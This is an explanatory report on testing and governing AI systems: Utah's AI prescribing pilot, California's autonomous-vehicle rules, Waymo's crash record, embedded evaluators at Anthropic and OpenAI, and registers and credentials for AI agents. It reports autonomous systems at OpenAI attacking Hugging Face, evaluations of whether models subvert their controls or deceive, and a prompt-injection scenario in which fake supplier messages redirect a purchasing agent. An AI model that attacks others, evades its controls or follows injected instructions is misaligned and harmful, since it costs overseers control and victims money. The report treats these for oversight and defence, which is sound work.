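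In October 2026 Utah began letting software from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the pilot is open only to adults and excludes severe acne and oral drugs. The software uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from treatments the company approved in advance.

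If the doctors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. At 0.6%, a service with 100,000 patients could still issue 600 wrong prescriptions.

Doctors will probably reject at least one of the first 100 prescriptions. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. If doctors rejected four of the 100, the upper bound on the true rejection rate would be about 9%. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the software made a mistake, because two dermatologists may prefer different creams. Agreement doesn't prove the prescription right either, especially if the doctor sees the software's choice before forming a view.

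The chance that a stage contains at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True failure rate | At least one failure in 100 patients | At least one failure in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 22% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The first stage will therefore expose software that often picks the wrong cream, and the second will probably expose an error that affects one patient in 200. Both will probably miss a severe reaction that affects one in 2,000.

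These figures assume that the doctor recognises every failure. If the app fails to establish that a patient is pregnant, a doctor who sees only the app's record will not know either, and so will not object to a cream that is unsuitable in pregnancy. A review on the day of the prescription will also miss harm that takes months to appear. Approval beforehand can stop a bad prescription, whereas a daily review may find it after the patient has started using the cream. That delay is easier to accept for a cream, which a patient can stop using, than for a drug that can do lasting damage in one dose.

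A staged release also needs a rule for what happens when doctors disagree with the software, because a set number of patients doesn't define what counts as passing. Utah's contract with Nolla (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) binds the company to the safety protocol in its proposal. For another of its AI pilots, the department requires more than 98% agreement over 250 cases and then more than 99% over 1,000. Some weak systems can still pass. Software that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of meeting the 98% threshold.

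The contract lasts twelve months, makes the company responsible for monitoring, and forbids it from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. It also states that Utah is relaxing certain rules, not endorsing the product. The review is not fully independent, since one of the doctors overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser. The state also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

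### California's mileage gates

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out the state's new minimum test mileages. A light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before its maker can get a permit for driverless testing or deployment. A vehicle that stays below 25 mph needs 10,000 miles. A truck of more than 10,000 pounds needs 500,000 miles with a test driver, and then another 500,000 without one before deployment. Up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles can come from other states, where the roads and weather may be quite different.

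Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car as dangerous as those drivers would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance. If a car does finish without one, the upper bound on its rate is 60 injury crashes per million miles, about sixteen times the human rate.

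The trucks' two blocks total a million miles. If nobody died in either block, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 300 per 100 million miles, 250 times the national rate. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the blocks as a single test. During the first block, a person at the wheel can prevent crashes that the software would have caused, and engineers will probably change the software before the second.

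Engineers can therefore learn little from counting crashes in a test of this size, but the rules also require companies to report more common warning signs. One is a system failure that makes the test driver take over. Another is hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The rules define hard braking as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A car may brake this hard often enough in 50,000 miles for engineers to measure the rate and identify the triggers. They would need separate evidence to show that fewer hard stops would mean fewer injuries.

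Requiring a set number of test miles before release will catch a car that keeps losing track of its lane or stopping for shadows, but is likely to miss a fault that needs several unusual conditions at once. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that the driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier, after a rare combination of errors. One of the system's diagnostic checks could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's position.

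Test miles are also driven one car at a time, so they cannot show what a whole fleet will do. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Testing a single car at a junction with its lights out might have revealed the hesitation, but not the effect of many cars hesitating at once.

### Waymo's crash record

Only a fleet already in service can drive enough miles to measure how often serious injuries occur. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crash rate, regardless of fault, with the estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas.

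| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals are approximate and assume that the benchmark is exact. They are calculated from the published reductions and the number of crashes avoided. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because the figures imply only about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

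Waymo recorded no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but this is stronger evidence of safety in some cities than in others. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the 67 million miles Waymo drove in Los Angeles, so luck is a very poor explanation for Waymo having none. They would have had about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove in Atlanta, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none over that distance about 15% of the time.

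Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to judge deaths separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. Companies across the industry had reported two deaths to NHTSA since 2021, according to a June 2026 California State Assembly paper.

Waymo carried out the comparison itself. Its researchers led the peer-reviewed papers behind the method, and it supplies both the mileage and the crash reports, which federal rules require it to file. It also publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they would have more trouble checking whether the data are complete. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates called an earlier edition of the data incomplete. When police reports are not available in time, Waymo marks a crash's status in the serious-injury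 category as unknown. The count includes only about three serious crashes, so a few more would matter. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out such vehicles too. This makes the comparison consistent, but it excludes cases where a Waymo taxi causes two other cars to collide without being hit itself.

Much of the disagreement is about the human benchmark. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may differ from city to city. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash.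 Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, fell by a similar amount.

Critics can more fairly object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, which is a higher standard. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared the fleet with recent car models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk or distracted driving.

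The benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. The record therefore provides no evidence against the DMV's decision to bar Waymo's cars from freeways.

Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions because dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part to analyse. The company therefore has to use tests to argue that the old record still applies to each new version. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 mainly concern how agents behave and only 14 mainly concern whether a test result stays valid over time. A company can keep counting after release, use the counts to trigger statistical alarms, and assess a repair with similar calculations, but this protects people only if someone can withdraw the system's permission to operate when the results are bad.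 Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a certificate places no bound on a system's subsequent behaviour if later evidence cannot revoke it.

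## How independent evaluation enters the decision to deploy

In the examples so far, the taxi company has chosen its own tests, run them and interpreted the results. An independent evaluator can check whether the company tested the right things and reported the results fairly. How much this protects anyone depends on what the evaluator can see, who can change its report, and what happens if it concludes that the system is not ready.

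### From commission to decision

Whoever writes the scope of an evaluation can shape the result before testing begins. If the taxi company asks an assessor only whether its cars detect cones, the assessor can truthfully answer yes, and nobody learns how the cars handle a flooded street. The assessor has more independence if it can add its own questions and list in its report any that the company turned down. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes its independent lab tests as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to a particular capability, though OpenAI still sets the scope.

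Payment also creates pressure, because an assessor that often fails its clients' systems may run out of clients. A regulator can reduce the pressure by choosing the assessor, and a contract can set a fee that doesn't depend on the result. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes no payment from Claude developer Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Personal ties can compromise an evaluator too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

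The evaluator then needs access to internal records, because an assessor who only rides in a driverless taxi learns much less than one who can read the car's logs and the engineers' records of failed tests. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed one of Anthropic's risk reports, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since an evaluator can leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it counted both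 incidents as near misses.

A company in a hurry to launch may not allow enough time for testing. In 2025 METR said it had little time to test two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A rushed test can still find real faults, but finding none is weak evidence that the system is safe. If the taxi assessor has time to test 300 lane closures instead of 3,000, a perfect score puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. The contract should therefore set a minimum testing period that starts only once the assessor's access works.

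The evaluator usually sends the company a draft so that the company can correct mistakes and point out confidential material. The company can also press for softer wording at this stage. The evaluator can guard against this by publishing what changed. For example, METR (2026) released both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix on the differences between them.

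Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion they cannot check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how far the findings rest on evidence they cannot see.

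Even a heavily redacted review can add to what a developer publishes. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect.

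The evaluator usually does not make the final decision to deploy. The person who does should not be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The decision-maker should also answer each of the evaluator's findings in writing, so that anyone investigating a later accident can see which warnings the company had and why it went ahead.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2026

AI developers have recently let some evaluators work inside their offices. In the summer of 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside the leading AI companies,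 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic's terms, as quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), allow METR to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR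 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

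Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), say that OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a point and explain how this limits its conclusions.

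METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

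The fourth organisation, Transluce, has set out its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI pays no fee but covers the computing costs. It must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of those requests and OpenAI's answers. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This restriction matters more than the right to redact, because it keeps the public from seeing any results on a whole subject. The complete findings go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see them.

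These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an evaluator what it has not asked about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators' advice can still lead to changes. After METR tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, OpenAI extended that monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

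None of this work would show that a robot or payment service built on one of these models is safe. The arrangements are useful here mainly as examples of contract terms. A taxi company's assessor would want METR's right to comment on redactions, and the freedom to publish what an engineer said without the company's confirmation.

### What a negative finding can stop

The same finding can block a product under one set of laws and have no legal effect under another.

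| Route | Who decides | Effect of a negative finding before launch |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | The authority can refuse approval |
| EU product law | A notified body, where the law requires one | No certificate, so the company cannot lawfully sell the product |
| California permit | The DMV, and the CPUC for passenger services | The agency can refuse the permit |
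| US federal vehicle law | The manufacturer | None automatically; NHTSA can act after sale |
| Advice to an AI developer | The developer | None automatically |

Under UN Regulation No. 185, a public authority decides whether a system can be deployed. The regulation relies more on the safety case than on fixed tests, so a refusal will often rest on the authority's judgement, which a manufacturer can dispute more easily than a failed braking test.

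Other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether a provision on authorities' powers also covered countries that receive approved vehicles, and Britain answered that it covered only the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer can choose which authority to approach, so one lenient or understaffed authority could allow vehicles with a weak safety case into several countries.

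In the European Union, member states designate organisations called notified bodies to assess certain products before sale. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the commercial pressure described above, although the body must meet legal standards of independence. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body assessing an AI system can examine the training data, require more tests and, if other methods are not enough, inspect the model itself. Few companies will face such an assessment, because the Act lets developers assess most of its listed high-risk uses themselves, including hiring and credit scoring. Under the Act, notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Cars fall under separate vehicle approval law, and an ordinary AI purchasing agent is not on the high-risk list.

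The Act originally applied its high-risk rules to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company planning a launch needs to confirm which dates apply to its product.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires permission before deployment. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road, and a named company must answer for how it drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme, planned to start in spring 2026, covers pilot passenger services. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

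California's DMV decides whether to allow deployment based on an application that the company compiles, including the required test miles. The DMV can refuse because of an outside expert's criticism, but the company does not have to commission an outside evaluation. Under federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that set no minimum for how well software drives. A car could therefore still be sold after an evaluator found that it drives dangerously, and NHTSA would have to establish a defect and seek a recall.

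An AI developer that receives a bad report from an independent evaluator may lose customers or attract regulators' attention, but it can still release the model. It can also choose not to invite the evaluator back.

### A good model in an unsafe system

A favourable report on a language model does not show that a manufacturer's purchasing agent built on it is safe, because the evaluator tested the model without the manufacturer's suppliers, payment service or staff. A weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes.

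Suppose a model resists 99.5% of the hidden instructions that testers put in its messages. A criminal posing as a supplier can keep sending messages, and if each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The criminal still gets nothing if the payment service pays only approved accounts, but one success may be enough if the manufacturer has let the agent edit the list of those accounts. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these two cases, because the model is the same in both.

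With a robot, the model's response time matters as well. An arm moving at one metre per second travels half a metre if the model takes half a second to respond. Even a model that always recognises a hand in the way may respond too late, so the arm needs a faster stop that does not depend on the model's response.

The whole system therefore needs a second evaluation, using the exact version, instructions, tools and permissions that the company will deploy. The evaluator should send forbidden requests directly to the payment service or motor controller to see whether the limits hold when the model fails. The evaluator should also disconnect sensors, delay messages and feed the system stale stock counts. If people are supposed to approve some actions, the evaluator should slip bad requests into their normal workload and measure how many they catch. Finally, the evaluator should test the system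 alongside whatever it will meet in use, such as a supplier's own agent or other taxis stuck at the same junction.

The report on the model is still a useful guide to where the system is likely to fail. If it shows that the model often misreads long documents, the second evaluator can concentrate on long contracts. Solaiman notes that assessing a complete agent is expensive and that the methods are still developing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the Singapore exchange, list among their research priorities better benchmarks that close the gap between how reliable agents appear in tests and how reliable they are in use.

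### A decision rule fixed before the tests

In an invented example, a manufacturer wants its AI purchasing agent to place 100,000 orders a year across four equally busy plants, with no person approving them. Its board will accept at most $400,000 a year in expected losses from bad orders, which cost $4,000 each on average.

An outside tester runs the complete system through 5,000 varied ordering cases and counts the bad orders that get past every control. The calculation extends the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the expected yearly loss is no more than

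u × (orders per year ÷ cases tested) × $4,000,

where u is 3.0 if the tester finds no uncaught errors, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 19.4 for twelve and 20.7 for thirteen. At 100,000 orders, one error gives a bound of about $380,000 and two give about $500,000. The agent can therefore have at most one error and still qualify for full release. At a single plant with 25,000 orders, twelve errors give about $390,000 and thirteen exceed the ceiling.

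The tester also tries to make the payment service pay unapproved accounts. Ordinary code restricts payments to approved accounts, so one success reveals a fault that an attacker could use repeatedly. The board and the tester sign the following rule before testing starts, and the first row that fits determines the outcome.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any payment to an unapproved account, or an unfinished evaluation | Refuse |
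| No more than one uncaught error | Approve all four plants |
| More errors, but no more than one outside orders from new suppliers | Approve all four plants on condition that a person approves every order from a new supplier |
| Two to twelve errors | Release at one plant |
| Thirteen or more errors | Refuse |

If an unfinished evaluation counts as a refusal, the manufacturer gains nothing by delaying access. The rule has to name new suppliers in advance because, once the errors are known, someone can nearly always find a category that happens to contain them. The condition also works only if the people approving orders from new suppliers catch the bad ones, and the tester should check that separately.

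This rule will hold back some good agents. Suppose the agent's true rate of uncaught errors is one in 2,000 cases, so that it would lose $200,000 a year, half the ceiling. It would make an average of 2.5 uncaught errors in 5,000 cases, and would have only about a 29% chance of making one or none. If it had no special problem with new suppliers, it would usually start at one plant. An agent that would lose the full $400,000 a year would have about a 4% chance of being approved for all four plants under the second row.

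More testing makes the good agent more likely to qualify for full release. With 20,000 cases, the rule could allow up to twelve errors, and the agent would pass about 79% of the time. The manufacturer can compare the cost of 15,000 more cases with the cost of starting at one plant, and it should choose between them before it sees any results.

The bound is wrong if the test cases are easier than real orders, or if the average loss is $10,000. It also covers only average losses, so the manufacturer still needs the daily spending limit.

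### Binding power or advice

An evaluator with binding power could stop a deployment, whereas an adviser has to persuade the company. Companies have strong reasons to resist bad news. Anthropic, for example, is planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Public criticism gives an adviser some influence, but the adviser has the least when launching is worth more to the company than its reputation. An outside veto would give developers an incentive to use existing methods, which Bengio and colleagues say could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They say developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use these methods.

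In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to verify. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence public so that others can develop standards. Without an agreed test, an evaluator with a veto would have to rely on personal judgement, and two competent evaluators might reach opposite decisions about the same model.

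A veto can also make it unclear who is responsible for an accident. The company could point to the evaluator's approval, while the evaluator could say that the company had withheld evidence. If the evaluator only advises, the decision and the blame stay with the company. A law that creates a veto would need to keep the company liable even after approval, require it to disclose relevant evidence, and let it appeal against a refusal.

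Independent evaluation takes a lot of staff time. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, including around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, six people could complete about ten such studies a year. If every deployment of an AI agent needed one, companies would have to wait, even with systems safer than what they replace, and evaluators would feel pressure to hurry. Evaluators can also come to depend on access that companies control, and companies would have more reason to court evaluators who could veto a deployment.

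The case for giving evaluators binding power is strongest where outsiders can repeat a test and a failure could do irreversible harm. A regulator could require tests of whether a car detects a row of cones in time to stop, or whether a payment service refuses to pay an unapproved account, without waiting for a science of AI intentions. For broader questions, such as whether a model would subvert its controls, an advisory role is more defensible for now, provided that the evaluator can publish its reasons and the company has to respond to them. Governments would still have to find the money and staff. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

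## Keeping a register of where systems run and what they control

An evaluator's approval covers one version of a system, with particular tools and permissions. To know whether that approval still applies, the operator needs a current register that lists each deployed system, its version, its owner and what it can control.

Suppose an AI company warns its customers that a version of its model follows instructions hidden in invoices. A manufacturer that uses the model has to find out which of its agents run that version, what each can move or spend, who can stop them, and what depends on them. A good register lets the manager on duty learn within minutes that eleven agents run the version and that four of them can pay suppliers, up to a combined $800,000 a day. Otherwise, the manager has to email every department while the agents continue to process invoices.

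### Two entries

A register has to list each unit separately, because an entry for "driving software 8.4" would not help anyone find the one car that missed an update. In 2012, outdated code on a single server cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million. The World Economic Forum recommends a separate authorisation record for each deployment of an agent, because the same agent can have different powers in two workflows. It suggests building a register from these records. The entries below are invented.

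| Field | Taxi | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Car 217, with its vehicle identification number | Buyer 3, at the second plant |
| Version | Driving software 8.4.1; map of 9 November | Model version by date; instructions 12; tool list 5 |
| Permission | State permit; safety case for 8.4 | Board approval for this plant; outside test of this exact version |
| What it controls | One 2.3-tonne car, up to 35 mph, in the central districts | $10,000 an order and $200,000 a day, to approved accounts only |
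| Owner | Head of city operations | Purchasing manager, second plant |
| Who can stop it | Fleet control room, at any hour | Duty buyer cancels its credential; payments desk freezes its account |
| What it depends on | Phone network, map service, remote assistance | Model company, stock database, payment service |
| What depends on it | Passengers on board; traffic behind it | A production line with four days of bearings in stock |
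| Last confirmed | 40 seconds ago, by the car | This morning, by an automatic check |

The last two rows are easy to leave out. Staff may hesitate to switch the agent off unless they know that the line has four days of bearings, so they can wait until tomorrow to find a human buyer. The confirmation time shows whether the rest of the entry is still reliable. If a car has been out of contact since Tuesday, the register should list its version as unknown instead of repeating Tuesday's value.

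The agent must not be able to edit its own entry. Staff need a copy of the register they can open when the company's network is down, since that may be when they most need the phone numbers in it. The entry can link to the agent's action logs, which are too large to keep in the register.

### Mapping dependencies

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* describes an agent that staff built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how anyone would detect that the agent had stopped working properly, and who would get the alert, nobody could answer. The builders knew their legal work well but had no training in keeping software reliable. According to the paper, procurement, finance and logistics departments have the same problem, and companies are accumulating important agents that nobody monitors.

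The paper's remedy starts with a dependency map, which lists the models, instructions, tools, data sources, files, permissions and schedules an agent needs, as well as whoever uses its output. Staff can follow the map from a faulty model to every agent that uses it, or from a late delivery back through the purchasing agent to a stock database that stopped updating.

People tracing the effects of a faulty model have to follow the register's links more than one step. A forecasting agent may run the model and pass its estimates to a purchasing agent that runs a different one. A search for the faulty model would find only the forecasting agent, although the purchasing agent is spending money based on those estimates.

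### Filling the register and finding what is missing

For vehicles, the operator can start with permits and vehicle identification numbers. A car keeps the same number through every software update, so the number reliably identifies the car but not its software version. The update server's log shows only what the company sent, and an installation can fail, so the operator needs a record of the version from the car itself. The car can compute a short digital fingerprint of its installed software each time it starts, then sign and send it. When an agent uses a model over the internet, the developer can change the model without changing its name, so the operator should request a dated version where the developer offers one.

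Systems tend to go unregistered when registration is a separate chore. A payment service can prevent this by issuing credentials, the digital keys agents use to prove their identity, only to agents with an entry in the register. Bengio and colleagues also advise operators to check credentials again when an agent or its model changes. If credentials expired after each change, someone would have to update the entry to get a new one.

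This doesn't catch agents that use employees' own logins. To find them, the company can search payment logs for orders placed faster than a person could type, network logs for traffic to AI companies, and its servers for large model files. It can also ask staff, who will be more forthcoming if they don't expect punishment. Not every experiment needs an entry. The World Economic Forum would bring an informally built agent into the formal process once the agent connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences.

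Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many agents remain hidden. In an invented example, payment logs reveal 40 agents and network logs reveal 30, of which 20 appear in both. The network search therefore found half of the agents that the payment search found. If it finds half of all agents, the total is

N ≈ (40 × 30) / 20 = 60.

The company has found 50 different agents, so about ten remain to be found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that an agent missed by one search is no more likely to be missed by the other. Both searches would miss an agent that runs on someone's personal laptop and pays with a personal card, so the true total is probably higher than 60.

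### Linking an action to a person

When an agent uses a manager's password to buy bearings, the payment log shows the manager as the buyer. Nobody can tell from the log whether the manager or the agent placed the order, and the company can't block the agent without locking out the manager. According to Bengio and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, argues that agents should instead act explicitly "on behalf of" someone, proving who they are and what they may do.

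This could work as follows for the purchasing agent, Buyer 3. The manager logs in and authorises the agent to spend up to $10,000 an order with approved suppliers until midnight. The company's login service issues a signed credential that states those terms and identifies the manager and the agent. When the agent places an order, it signs the request with its own secret key. The payment service checks both signatures, compares the order with the terms and records the result. An investigator can later trace the order to the agent, then find the operator in the register and the manager in the credential.

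Agents increasingly hand work to other agents. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, the second agent may do only what both agents have permission to do. For example, if Buyer 3 can pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 and a shipping agent can pay anyone up to $2,000, the shipping agent can pay only approved suppliers, up to $2,000, when it works for Buyer 3. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, too briefly for permanent credentials, but they can carry temporary ones that name the registered agent that started them.

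A valid signature doesn't prove that the manager wanted the order. If a supplier's message has redirected the agent, the agent will still sign the fraudulent order. A thief with a copy of the key can sign orders too, although Google limits this risk by tying an agent's credentials to the computing environment it runs in.

Companies already use parts of this system. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests and that Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, verifies signed requests using keys that agents' operators publish. Common standards are at an earlier stage. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI agent standards initiative in 2026, and its cybersecurity centre is examining how to apply identity checks to agents. Singapore's guidance describes identity as a basic way to limit what agents can do.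 A Chinese standards committee is drafting a common code for agents and rules for registering them and issuing credentials. The World Economic Forum describes proposals for a naming service that agents could use to find one another, and for an "agent passport" that would carry proof of an agent's permissions across borders. A company that adopts one of these schemes today may have to replace it.

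### What existing registers record

Governments already require several kinds of record for vehicles, drones, algorithms and models.

| Register | Records | Leaves out | Who can read it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California permits and operating maps | Company, approved area and conditions | Each car's software version and position | Public | Yes |
| US drone remote identification | Serial number or session code, position, speed, location of the controls or take-off point | Software, purpose, degree of autonomy | Anyone nearby; only authorities can look up the owner | Yes |
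| EU trading algorithm identifiers | Which algorithm chose or executed a trade | The model behind it, its trading limits | Regulators | Yes |
| EU database of high-risk AI | Provider, purpose, whether the system is on the market | Number of copies, permissions, most private users | Mostly public | Start date unclear |
| US banks' model inventories | Purpose, inputs, restrictions, people responsible | Under the new guidance, generative and agentic AI | The bank and its supervisors | Guidance only |

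California's maps show where a company is allowed to drive, which can differ from where it drives today. A California Public Utilities Commission document shows the larger Northern California area that the DMV approved for Waymo on 21 November 2025. A year later, that map would not have shown that the DMV had just barred the cars from freeways.

Drone identification is the only one of the five that works in real time. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires most registered drones to broadcast their details by radio. Someone standing underneath can pick up the signal with a phone and report the drone's number, but only the authorities can connect it to a name, much as with a car's number plate.

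Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to name the person or algorithm responsible for each trade they report. Firms give each algorithm an identifier, which must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy, and must keep using it. Regulators can therefore collect all of one algorithm's trades, even from several exchanges. But they can't use the identifiers to find every firm that relies on the same faulty model, because each firm creates its own identifiers.

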